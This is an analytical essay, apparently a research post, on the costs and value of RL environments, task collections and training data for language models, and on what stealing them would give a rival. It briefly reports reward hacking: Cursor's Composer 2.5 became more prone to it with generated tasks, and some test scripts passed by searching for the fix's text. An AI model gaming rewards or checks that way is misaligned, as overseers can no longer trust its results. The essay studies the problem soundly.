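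Xiaomi's own report puts the emphasis on RL. It describes the SFT stage as short and gives scores from the start and end of RL on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering:

| | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 1.02 trillion | 310 billion |
| Score at the start of RL | 58.4 | 48.7 |
| Score at the end of RL | 72.6 | 65.7 |
| Gain | 14.2 | 17.0 |
| Spending on RL | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
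| Spending per point gained | about $183,000 | about $53,000 |

After RL, the smaller model scored higher than the larger one had before RL, although it has less than a third as many weights. On this test, $0.9 million of RL, a small sum by the industry's standards, therefore raised the score more than a threefold increase in model size did.

These figures start after SFT, so they can't settle how much SFT contributed. A model fresh from pretraining might score close to zero on such a test simply because it can't yet call the tools. Compared with that score, SFT would appear to account for most of the 58.4 points, even if it had mainly taught the model the right format. This could reconcile ChinaTalk's reading with Xiaomi's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this split for another model, in which a short SFT phase teaches the formats for answers and tool calls and introduces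 some habits of reasoning, and RL develops the abilities.

The stages also overlap in the data they use. Xiaomi's mid-training, which came before SFT, included recorded attempts by AI agents at coding, research and other tasks, so the models' scores before RL already reflected some learning from environments. Another developer might put the same recordings in its SFT stage and report a larger gain from SFT.

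Mistral's public scores don't show how much each training stage contributed. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* covers a preview that Mistral released while post-training was still under way. Mistral reported a score of 61.7% for the preview on the same version of DeepSWE, between the larger MiMo model's scores before and after RL. ChinaTalk gives no scores to support its statement about RL, so the statement is weak evidence.

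The independent test results show that size alone explains little of the difference in models' scores. Mistral's preview has 1.05 trillion weights and scored 38 on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is about as large, scored 46, and GLM-5.3-Flash, with about 320 billion weights, scored 42. Training materials are an obvious candidate for explaining the gaps, but so are the amount of compute and the skill of the teams.

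### Does practice at one task improve others?

The value of an environment depends heavily on transfer, the extent to which training on one kind of work improves performance on another. If transfer is strong, a few excellent environments could raise a model's general ability, but if it is weak, a developer needs separate training material for each kind of work.

Xiaomi trained its models on coding, office workflows, visual work and cybersecurity, and their scores rose in all four. Xiaomi presents this as a sign of more general ability, but to demonstrate transfer it would have to train on coding alone, for example, and then test office work. Xiaomi also claims that varying the tasks and the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) improves generalisation. This is plausible, since a model that has used only one set of tools may learn their quirks.

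One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. This may be partly why another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. A researcher advised that the tasks in a collection should resemble one another and draw on common skills, which suggests that the researcher expects transfer mainly between similar kinds of work. These are informed impressions, but the interviewees describe no experiments to support them.

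In *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, a researcher described how one Chinese team worked on its model. The team mapped the model's abilities as a tree covering more than twenty basic skills and eighty or ninety professional settings. It then worked along the branches, adding data, adjusting the mixture and checking which abilities had improved and which had not changed. The need for such detailed work suggests that training on a handful of tasks does not improve every ability.

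Some teams go further and train specialists separately. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes running RL on one domain at a time and then merging the specialists' weights into a single model. This method would give up a lot if practice in one domain strongly helped the others. The team chose it largely for convenience, because each specialist needs less computing hardware, different groups can work independently, and the team avoided spending time stabilising RL on a mixture of domains. The choice suggests that the loss was tolerable but doesn't show how large it was.

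Mercor told Huxiu that the leading developers have obtained only 2 to 5% of the data they need. Mercor sells data, so it benefits from a low estimate, and the estimate makes sense only if transfer between tasks is weak. In that case, a stolen collection of legal tasks would mostly help with legal work, and a thief would need to take many collections to get a model as versatile as the leader's.

### How buyers test what they buy

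According to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), Chinese developers have started running ablations on the data they buy. They test vendors one at a time to check whether each vendor's data improves a model, and they permanently drop those that fail. As in the pretraining experiments, they train with and without the new data and compare the results.

Buyers have good reason to check training data. Huxiu describes a Beijing developer's order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming, at 50 yuan each. The order passed through layers of subcontractors until students were doing the work for 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. Buyers typically inspect 3 to 5% of a delivery, so the subcontractors did the first 5% carefully and filled in the rest with scripts. A dataset like this could pass inspection without improving a model at all.

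One training team told Huxiu that 10,000 to 100,000 data items of sufficient quality can bring a model to quite a high standard in some specialties. Huxiu reports a price of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan per item for records of real users' behaviour. At that price, 10,000 items would cost 10 to 30 million yuan.

The same batch of data sometimes works for one developer and not for another. Buyers' testing methods may be partly to blame. Huxiu says buyers often judge a delivery by eye or try it on a very small model, which may not respond to the data as a large one would. Another possible explanation is that an ablation measures what a dataset adds to everything the buyer already has. A set of contract-law tasks may be valuable to a developer with no legal data and useless to one that has bought something similar. Because a dataset's value would then depend partly on the buyer, no single number could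 express it.

Vendors can also distort the tests. Huxiu describes data companies that publish a very hard benchmark, let the leading models fail it and then sell training material from the same source. Millidge remarks that good data is data resembling the test, and these companies exploit that. A developer that buys the material will see its score rise, and an ablation will show that the data caused the gain, even if the model has not become any better at the underlying job.

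Buyers blacklist some vendors, which shows that they can tell some useless data from useful data and that the difference matters to them. Neither article gives the number of points a good purchase adds, so blacklisting is better evidence of variation in quality than of the size of the benefit.

### Separating environments from compute

RL uses tasks and compute together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. For each update of the weights, Xiaomi gave its model 1,568 tasks and had it make 16 attempts at each, about 25,000 attempts in all. A typical attempt used more than 100,000 tokens. Of the money spent on RL for the larger model, 43.8% went to these attempts, 43.5% to updating the weights and 12.7% to grading. The $2.6 million therefore covers compute but not the cost of building the tasks.

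Xiaomi also increased the number of attempts per update, the variety of environments and the compute used for grading all at the same time. Its report plots the DeepSWE score against cumulative spending, and the score rises steadily for both models. This shows that more compute used on these environments improved the models. The plot has no line for the same spending on fewer or poorer environments, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the environments. Mercor's demonstration with GLM-4.7 leaves the same question open, because Foody gave no score for the same compute used on cheaper tasks.

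The missing experiment would resemble Patel and Han's. A developer would keep the base model, RL method and number of attempts fixed and change only the tasks. It could then repeat the comparison with a larger compute budget. Xiaomi has published a set of environments and its training software, so outsiders can now attempt small versions of the experiment.

Even that experiment might not yield a fixed share for environments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them, and environments probably behave somewhat like this. With very little compute, a developer can't make enough attempts to learn from hard tasks, however good the tasks are. More compute also doesn't help once the model always passes the tasks. Between those limits, the same collection is worth more to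 a developer that can run more attempts.

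## Does someone who obtains the environments and data obtain the ability?

Someone who steals environments still has to train a model on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent, so its value depends heavily on what the thief already has. Stolen environments would cover part of the data. The thief would still need a base model, compute for rollouts, software for large-scale RL, the tools the tasks require, and people who know which tasks to use when. Some of these are free to download, while others cost millions of dollars.

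### What the thief still has to supply

How much someone gains from a set of environments depends on how good their model already is. Cursor tested this with an open-weight coding model of 30 billion weights while developing Composer 2, a model for its coding tool (Cursor Research Team, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). The team gave the model a small, a medium or a large amount of mid-training on code, fine-tuned each version on a small dataset, and then trained all three with identical RL runs in the same environments. The better a version predicted code before RL, the higher its reward after the same number of RL updates. With only three versions of one fairly small model, the experiment shows the direction of the effect better than its size, and a longer RL run might have narrowed the gap.

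Generating rollouts takes a lot of hardware. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect, which operates the public environment hub, trained a 106-billion-weight model. Each RL update used 16 rollouts for each of 256 tasks, or 4,096 in total. Training ran on 480 Nvidia H200 chips, nearly three quarters of which only generated rollouts. An update took about 25 minutes, or about 200 chip-hours, which would cost about $500 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. The coding tasks also needed more than 4,000 sandboxes, sealed-off computers that run the model's code, at once.

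The software for all this is now largely free. Prime Intellect has published prime-rl, the system it used. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes running RL on Miles, another open-source system. A thief could also rent part of the system. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, said in a statement that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models and RL for customers (reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026).

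A team with free software can still fail in many ways. RL systems usually generate rollouts with one program and update the weights with another. Senghaas and colleagues found that the two programs could compute quite different probabilities for the same token from the same weights, and that this could crash a run after several days. They addressed this by ignoring tokens for which the two probabilities differed too much. Cursor's team found that a faster, less exact form of division made training break down after roughly a hundred updates in one number format, but did no harm in another. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which describes how the cloud company and the Agentica research group trained a coding model, reports that the team started so many environments at once that the program managing them crashed.

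Each of these faults might delay a new team by days or weeks. But earlier teams have published their solutions, often with the code, so a thief starting now can avoid many of their mistakes. I expect software problems to stop a small group of amateurs more often than a company that already trains models.

Many environments also depend on something outside their own files. Prime Intellect's web-research environment sends its queries to Serper, a commercial search service, so a copy works only for someone with a Serper account or a substitute. Cursor trains its models with the same tools its customers use. Some of these, such as a search that finds code by meaning, run outside the environment, so the company maintains a copy of its servers to supply them during training. Someone who stole only the environment files would have to rebuild those tools or remove them.

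For ordinary bug-fixing tasks, the adjustment is much smaller. Senghaas and colleagues adapted two existing sets of tools for such tasks to their model by rewriting a prompt, replacing one tool and changing how the software reads the model's commands. A thief with a different product would want to make such changes anyway, because the model has to learn the tools it will use in that product.

The task files don't contain what the people running the training know about when to use each task and how to correct bad habits. Cursor's team used harder tasks more often in the later stages, judging difficulty by how many steps and how much reasoning the rollouts took. The team also watched for bad habits and added rewards to correct them as they appeared. At one point the model began writing long chains of reasoning into code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

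A thief who lacks the owner's notes can use software to recover some of the missing information. Prime Intellect's prime-rl sorts tasks into easy, normal and hard by how often the model solves them, and discards rollouts from tasks that the model always or never solves. Before training, Prime Intellect also estimated the difficulty of most of its problems by having a small model with 4 billion weights attempt each one 8 or 16 times. A thief could do the same with little computing power. The right mixture of mathematics, coding and other work is harder to recover, because finding it can take several training runs.

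### What theft would save

A developer would pay $2 million to $20 million for 10,000 tasks at the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each. Compute would add another $24 million, based on an estimate of $2,400 per task from the environment vendor Mechanize.

| | Tasks at $200 | Tasks at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Building 10,000 tasks | $2 million | $20 million |
| Compute for training on them | $24 million | $24 million |
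| Combined bill | $26 million | $44 million |
| Share saved by stealing the tasks | 8% | 45% |

Someone who steals the finished weights instead saves the entire $26 million to $44 million, as well as the cost of the base model.

The compute estimate has a large effect on these shares, and it is a forecast rather than a measurement. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, published it in August 2025 as a projection for about a year later. They assumed that a rollout would take 500,000 tokens and priced them at $15 per million, which was what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4:

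*500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per rollout*

*$7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 per task in one training run*

*$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 per task*

The five runs include both research runs and the training of finished models. A thief who trains only one model would pay $480 per task, or $4.8 million for all 10,000. Stealing the tasks would then save 29% of the total cost at the lower task price and 81% at the higher one.

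The estimate uses the price of Grok 4, which includes any profit xAI makes, so a thief with its own chips would pay less per token. But the estimate covers only the cost of generating rollouts. Generation made up 43.8% of what Xiaomi spent on RL for its larger model, and if that ratio held here, including weight updates and grading would more than double the total.

Mechanize sells tasks, and its founders use the estimate to argue that developers should buy expensive ones. They reason that tasks and compute are complements, so a developer that spends $2,400 of compute on a $100 task wastes most of the compute. The founders therefore have an interest in a high figure for compute. The same high figure suggests that stealing the tasks would save a thief only a small part of the total cost.

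The table also omits some of the owner's costs. Developers pay people to find tasks that are broken or too easy to cheat on, then discard those tasks. If the owner had to buy 20,000 tasks to end up with 10,000 good ones, stealing the good ones would save $4 million to $40 million, or 14% to 63% of the combined bill. The owner also paid for experiments with different mixtures of tasks, but the thief can avoid repeating them only by stealing their results.

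If Erdil and colleagues are right that poor tasks waste compute, stolen tasks could also be worth more to a thief than the owner paid for them. If the thief's own tasks would have wasted half of a $24 million compute budget, stealing better ones that cost the owner $2 million would save the thief $12 million of compute.

For smaller models, the tasks can be by far the largest expense. Together AI and Agentica trained DeepSWE-Preview, a model with 32 billion weights, on 4,500 tasks using 64 Nvidia H100 chips for six days. At $2.50 per chip-hour, those 9,200 or so chip-hours would cost $23,000, or about $5 per task. The tasks were free, but at $200 each they would have cost $900,000. At the same chip price, Prime Intellect's rollouts cost about 12 cents each, compared with Mechanize's $7.50. These models are much smaller than a leading developer's flagship, and their rollouts are much shorter,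 so the range of 8% to 45% applies to a thief who trains a very large model on long tasks.

### Starting from an open base model

Several teams have legally combined someone else's model with good tasks, as a thief of environments would have to do. The newest resulting model is Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026. The figures below for it and three earlier models come from the developers' own reports, The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) and The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

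| Model | Starting model | Tasks | Compute | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview (2025) | Qwen3-32B | 4,500 bug-fixing tasks | 64 H100 chips for six days | 23% on SWE-bench Verified | 42% |
| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | GLM-4.5-Air base model | About 73,000 problems in five fields, plus bug fixing | 512 H200 chips for two months, including test runs | 61.5% on LiveCodeBench, for the base model owner's own version | 69.3% |
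| Composer 2 (2026) | Kimi K2.5 | A large set of coding tasks | About three times what the starting model took | 36.0% on CursorBench | 61.3% |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | Kimi K2.5 | 25 times more generated tasks than Composer 2 | 85% of the total | 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.8% |

DeepSWE-Preview (not the DeepSWE test in Xiaomi's report) is the clearest case because its two scores were measured before and after RL, with nothing else changed. SWE-bench Verified measures bug fixing in public software projects, and the team removed training tasks that came from the same projects. OpenAI stopped reporting results on this test after finding that leading models could reproduce the correct fixes from memory, as Cursor's team notes. But memorised fixes would also have raised the score before RL, so they are a poor explanation for the 19-point gain.

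The DeepSWE team also tried two other task collections, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, with limited success, and the model failed every attempt on many of the tasks. This is good evidence that the choice of environments matters, because the starting model and the people were the same. It is weaker evidence that an outside team could have done as well with R2E-Gym, the successful collection, because two of the people who built it were on the DeepSWE team.

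INTELLECT-3 is closer to the case of a thief, because Prime Intellect took many of its tasks from collections made by unrelated groups. The logic problems and their graders came from the SynLogic project, and the web-research questions came from Z.ai, the Chinese company that also made the base model. To test the web-research environment, Senghaas and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 884 worked examples and then ran 122 RL updates, during which its reward rose. Z.ai's questions thus improved another company's model on Prime Intellect's software. Some of the borrowed material needed repair. For example, the automatic check for mathematics rejected a noticeable share of correct answers, so the team had a language model review every rejection.

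The finished model beat Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base on all six tests that the team reports, by 1.1 to 8.0 points. An outsider with mostly public materials can therefore outdo a base model's owner, at least on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code. But the environments were not the only cause of the lead. Before RL, the team fine-tuned the model on datasets that together contain about 220 billion tokens, including reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, another open-weight model. Test scores rose further during RL and were still rising when it ended, but the comparison with Z.ai's version measures the combined effect of fine-tuning and RL.

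Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 depends a good deal on the test. It scored 25 points higher on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, the gain was 8.6 points when Cursor ran both models with its own tools. Cursor measured Kimi's score as 65.1%, but Moonshot reports 73.0%, which would reduce the gain to 0.7 points. On Terminal-Bench, which covers a wider range of work, using Moonshot's score for Kimi reduces the gain from 14.4 to 10.9 points. Some of what Composer 2 learned was probably how to work with Cursor's tools, which is useful to Cursor's customers but would be less useful to a thief with another product.

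Composer 2.5 has also done well in tests that Cursor didn't run. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents and first on that firm's selection of hard software tasks. Cursor's gains therefore probably don't come only from tests that suit its product. But both Composer models went through mid-training on a large amount of code before RL, and the published scores don't separate the effect of mid-training from that of RL.

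These cases support the view that environments are worth more to a thief now than when all strong base models were closed. At that time, a thief would have had to train a base model first, which only a few companies could afford. Now anyone can download Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise a similar concern about post-training techniques, which they consider cheap and simple enough for small teams to use on public base models.

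Cursor's spending complicates this argument, because a thief who copied its environments and wanted the same result would get the base model free but still have to pay for most of the compute. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the base model, The Indian Express reports. Cursor therefore used roughly three times as much compute as went into Kimi K2.5. If the remaining 15% for Composer 2.5 is also Kimi's share, Cursor used nearly six times as much for that model. DeepSWE-Preview needed very little compute, but it was far behind the leading models.

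All the gains are also fairly narrow. Cursor specialised its models entirely in coding, and Together AI reports only bug-fixing results for DeepSWE-Preview. INTELLECT-3 covers more subjects, but its reported tests are mostly of mathematics, code and exam-style questions. None of these projects turned an open model into one that matches the leading models across the full range of tasks. Each project also relied on a starting model that another company had paid to train. Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.5 could already do some of the work before the new training, so the environments improved an existing ability.

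Cursor is now moving away from borrowed base models. It announced that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. This suggests that the company sees a limit to what it can get from Kimi K2.5. It may also simply be using its new access to one of the world's largest data centres, since SpaceX had announced plans to buy Cursor.

Teams are more likely to publish a successful run than a failed one, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. DeepSWE's two disappointing task collections appear only in a short list of experiments that didn't work. A thief can't tell in advance whether a stolen collection will work well, though one that a leading developer has kept using is probably among the better ones.

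### Stealing a dataset or a pipeline instead

A thief needs far fewer resources to use a finished SFT dataset than to use an environment, because there are no sandboxes, graders or tools to run and no rollouts to generate. Zhao and colleagues, for example, collected 3.5 billion tokens of worked examples. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one pass over this dataset with a 32-billion-weight model takes about 6.7 × 10^20 operations. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that is about 470 chip-hours, or $1,200 at $2.50 an hour. DeepSWE-Preview's RL run took about twenty times as many chip-hours on a model of the same size.

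A dataset takes little compute to use, yet it can give a model more ability than an environment suite can. Together AI later used the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B to generate 258,000 attempts at 51,000 bug-fixing tasks, then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 155,000 attempts that passed the tests. The resulting model scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt per problem, compared with 42% for DeepSWE-Preview, which started from the same model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the later project used eleven times as many tasks and trained on the output of a model fifteen times the size of the one being trained.

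That help is probably a large part of the explanation. Some of the tasks came from SWE-smith, one of the collections that had barely improved Qwen3-32B in RL. A small model can learn from a larger model's solution to a task that the small model always fails. The owner of such a dataset has paid for the tasks and for the large model's rollouts, and a thief gets the results of both.

However, imitation does little for a model that is already as good as the source of the dataset, because the data contains only what that source could do. Imitation may also combine poorly with RL. The DeepSWE team fine-tuned four versions of Qwen3-32B on attempts by Anthropic's Claude models and then ran RL on each, but saw no improvement after 100 updates. Prime Intellect did get further gains from RL after supervised fine-tuning, so DeepSWE's failure may have had more to do with its particular examples than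 with running RL after fine-tuning.

Someone who holds the environments can produce such datasets whenever a better model becomes available. Together AI's method needs the tasks, working sandboxes and a strong open-weight model, but no RL software, so it would suit a thief without the skill to run large-scale RL. An environment suite is therefore more versatile than a dataset, but using it takes more equipment and work.

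Someone who steals a data-generation pipeline has to run it to get any tasks. This takes compute and raw material, such as the public code changes that Zhao and colleagues started from. If the pipeline turns private records into tasks, a copy is of little use to someone without similar records. The pipeline also needs a language model at least as capable as the one it was designed for. An open-weight model may be enough, but if the prompts and filters rely on the strengths of the owner's best unreleased model, a weaker substitute may write faulty complaints or accept bad tests.

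Checking the output takes skill as well. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times more generated tasks than its predecessor and warned that this had made the model more prone to reward hacking. Its engineers used AI monitoring tools to find the problems. Someone who stole the pipeline without the monitoring tools might not notice such problems until after the training run.

Where generated tasks work, the pipeline that makes them is a better target for theft than any finished batch, because a thief with a suitable model can use it to make as many new tasks as their compute allows. Erdil and colleagues predicted in 2025 that leading developers would largely give up generated tasks in favour of ones that experts spend months preparing, because generated tasks tend to resemble one another and provide a weaker signal. Cursor then improved its model while using many more generated tasks. But that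 is one company's success in coding, where tests can catch many faulty tasks, so the prediction could still hold for law or medicine.

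## How soon do these assets go out of date or get rebuilt by others?

A stolen or purchased collection is useful only while it gives its holder an advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this period the shelf life and say it can end when progress makes the asset obsolete or when someone else develops the same thing independently. They say some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others for years. They were writing about techniques, but tasks and environments can lose their value in the same two ways.

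### When a model outgrows its tasks

A model learns through RL only from tasks on which some of its attempts score better than others, so a task has to suit the model's ability. Barber and Denain's interviewees set a lower limit of about 2 to 3% on the pass rate, and one of them said a developer might drop a task once its pass rate reached about 70%. For a pass rate p and n rollouts, the arithmetic behind the lower limit is:

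*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

If each rollout has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 64 passes is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. At a pass rate of 0.1%, it falls to about 6%.

| Pass rate | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 12% |

Suppose a thief copies 10,000 tasks that the leading developer's model passes 2% of the time and the thief's own model passes 0.1% of the time. If each company makes 64 attempts at every task, each runs 640,000 rollouts, but the leader gets a learning signal from about 7,300 tasks and the thief from about 620. The thief therefore needs nearly twelve times as many rollouts per useful task.

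The lower limit also depends on the compute budget. A developer that can run only 16 attempts per task needs a pass rate of about 8% to have the same 73% chance of at least one success. In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate desktop software. They gave 10% and 90% as example limits and, within that range, concentrated their attempts on tasks with a pass rate near 50%.

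An RL run can fail entirely if the task is too hard for the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all. The remedy was to use an easier task, increase the difficulty gradually and check before the run that scores varied within each group.

A follower can still train a model on tasks that it initially fails on every attempt. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that mixing in easier tasks worked where several more elaborate methods failed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) first gave the model partial credit for each test it passed. Training on partial credit alone stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one attempt in 10,000 fully correct, but the model had improved enough for training to continue with the usual all-or-nothing score. One of Barber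 and Denain's interviewees recommended mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the 0% tasks become learnable as the model improves. A stolen collection of tasks of widely varying difficulty would therefore be much more useful to a follower than one with only the leader's hardest tasks.

The training signal from a task fades gradually as the model's pass rate approaches 100%. When a model passes a task 70% of the time, a group of 16 attempts almost always includes a failure, so the model can still learn from it. Developers presumably drop such a task because the model has little left to gain. At a 95% pass rate, all 16 attempts succeed 44% of the time, and at 99% they do so 85% of the time. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) proposes getting more out of these nearly solved tasks by having the model continue from the opening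 part of a failed attempt.

A model can outgrow a set of tasks within a single training run. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model on three families of generated environments. Its average score on a test covering five families rose from 0.204 to 0.815. If those scores are close to pass rates, the tasks went from well within the useful range to so easy that a developer might discard them. Harder tasks should last longer, perhaps the six to eight months in which Halluminate estimates that environments have to double in complexity.

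Training tasks from last year that no longer improve a leading developer's model may be about the right difficulty for a competitor's model that is a year behind. A developer that wants to keep competitors from catching up therefore has reason to keep guarding its old tasks after it stops using them.

### Why vendors sell quickly

ChinaTalk explains that an environment loses value as models improve and as more developers' models gain the abilities it teaches. Eventually a buyer might as well have a model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra make the environment. Since each additional sale costs almost nothing, vendors have an incentive to sell an environment to as many customers as they can before its value disappears.

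To illustrate this incentive, suppose a collection sells for $1 million today and its price halves every six months. A vendor that sells to five customers today earns $5 million, while one that makes one sale today and one in each of the next four quarters earns about $2.8 million. Selling to five developers at once also means that each gets less of an advantage from the collection. Theft may then do little further damage to its exclusivity.

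### Building the same tasks again

Coding tasks offer the clearest evidence that others can rebuild an asset. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its model on 24,667 coding tasks built from public software projects. Two months later, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complained in *SWE-Universe* that developers working at this scale had not disclosed the technical details. Their own method had produced 807,693 tasks, about 33 times as many. Most of the team worked at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. They must have started well before DeepSeek's report came out, so the two companies were probably solving the same problem at the same time.

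Chen and colleagues filtered 33.3 million pull requests from five years of GitHub history down to about 1 million. For each one, an AI agent set up the software and wrote a test script, which had to pass the same before-and-after check that Zhao and colleagues used. Some scripts passed by searching the source files for the text of the repair without running anything, so another check rejected those. The agent succeeded for about 76% of the candidates.

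The quality of the tasks is harder to establish. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate them, and it found them about as good as those in SWE-rebench, a 2025 collection with one thirty-eighth as many tasks. But on examples that people had labelled, the model was right only 79% of the time. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that some task descriptions are ambiguous and some tests don't match the task.

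Other developers build on published methods. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes reaching about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages by extending SWE-smith, which plants bugs in existing code, and three similar projects. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) also used SWE-smith and filtered out the simplest bugs by counting the lines and files they affected. The *Beam Model Technical Report* drew on the methods of Chen and colleagues nine months after they appeared. *R2E-Gym* (2025), the collection behind DeepSWE-Preview, had already argued that synthetic tasks make this kind of training easier to scale.

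For other kinds of work, developers increasingly have a model write the entire environment. DeepSeek's agent collects data for a category such as travel planning and stores it in a database. It then writes tools for querying the data, a simple task, a program that solves the task and a program that checks the answer. After that, it makes the task harder step by step, updating both programs each time. In one example, the user wants a three-day trip with no repeated cities, hotels or restaurants, and the meal budget depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding such a plan means searching a huge number of combinations, but a short program can check a finished plan.

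DeepSeek kept a task only if its model solved it at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. A month later, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) listed 50,000 tasks of this general kind for an earlier Xiaomi model, along with 30,000 coding tasks and 150,000 search tasks.

Academic groups have built similar collections. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) released 79,925 tasks for 6,800 simulated tool environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes how a model creates a database, fills it with invented records, and then writes the tools and the checks. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes shopping, music and finance apps from scratch without internet access. A follower doesn't need access to a closed model. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) used an open-weight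 Qwen model to rewrite problems as realistic scenarios and kept those for which the model gave the same answer three times.

| Collection | Published | Size | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castellani and colleagues | November 2025 | 79,925 tasks | Simulated tools |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, coding | December 2025 | 24,667 tasks | Public code changes |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, general | December 2025 | 4,417 tasks | Generated databases and tools |
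| Chen and colleagues | February 2026 | 807,693 tasks | Public code changes |
| Lv and colleagues | July 2026 | More than 24,000 tasks, plus nearly 3,000 "high-quality" RL tasks | Real desktop software |
| Shen and colleagues | September 2026 | 3,300 environments | Mathematical models with known solutions |

These environments can be very cheap. Shen and colleagues put the cost of theirs at a few cents each. *CrossEnv* (2026), which combines existing environments into longer tasks, needs about 4,000 tokens per candidate task. At $15 per million tokens, the price Erdil and colleagues assumed for rollouts, each candidate costs about 6 cents. Tasks made by experts usually cost $200 or more, over 3,000 times that.

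The cheap tasks work as software, at least in the one sample that *CrossEnv* reports. Reference solutions solved all 100 randomly chosen tasks, and in a smaller set of tests, leaving out a required step always prevented full credit. But a task that passes these checks can still be too easy or teach a skill that nobody needs.

Developers can also take environments from public collections. Prime Intellect pays outside programmers bounties to add environments to its hub. Barber and Denain mention AI research tasks and textbook questions as examples. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* report lists Prime Intellect among the public sources of its coding tasks.

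### Tasks that are harder to mass-produce

Generating a difficult task is harder than generating one that runs. *AutoGym* (2026) argues that when a model writes a task in a single pass, another model of similar ability can often solve it, however convoluted the wording. Lv and colleagues produced more than 24,000 tasks with working graders, but only about one "high-quality" RL task for every eight of them. They obtained the high-quality tasks by rewriting tasks after studying a trained model's attempts.

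Much of the cost therefore moves from writing tasks to checking them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that even a task with working tests may be too vague for a model to produce the solution the tests require. Xiaomi has an agent attempt each coding task four times, then has a second agent check the attempts for correct solutions that failed or wrong ones that passed. Where a reference solution exists, Xiaomi also runs the tests eight times to check that the results don't vary by chance. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) describes 64 tasks first drafted by Claude Opus 5, with human review as the main cost, and suggests that leading models may eventually take over the review as well.

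Very long tasks are even more expensive. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) contains only 20 tasks, each of which would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept a task that no model can solve if a person had solved it without seeing the answer. Paying an expert $150 an hour to do that would cost $6,000 to $60,000 for each of these tasks. RL on them is also slow. Agents get up to ten hours per attempt, so a group of 16 attempts could take 160 hours of machine time.

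However, *SWE-Marathon* is a test set, and test sets need far fewer tasks than training does, so its small size is weak evidence that nobody can build more. Eight of its 20 tasks involve cloning or reproducing existing software libraries, so the original can serve as the answer key. Xiaomi also uses agents to lengthen coding tasks by adding requirements and linking more parts of the program. The difficulty of building long coding tasks may therefore be temporary.

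Expert work is also easy to reuse when its results are public. Xiaomi built cybersecurity tasks from OSS-Fuzz, a public project that finds bugs in open-source software and supplies tens of thousands of manually confirmed cases. The agent has to trigger a particular bug. The grader compares the type and location of the crash with the original bug report, so no expert has to judge each attempt. Law firms and hospitals publish much less of their work, and few of their tasks have such a simple check. Legal and medical tasks should therefore be harder to rebuild, although none of this research tests that directly.

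Mass-producing tasks hasn't replaced buying them, even in coding. Xiaomi generates coding tasks in five ways and uses public collections, but still licenses tasks from vendors and says these add variety. The published counts also come from companies that describe their methods openly, so the counts are weak evidence of how hard it would be to rebuild the best private collections.

### Pipelines last longer than their products

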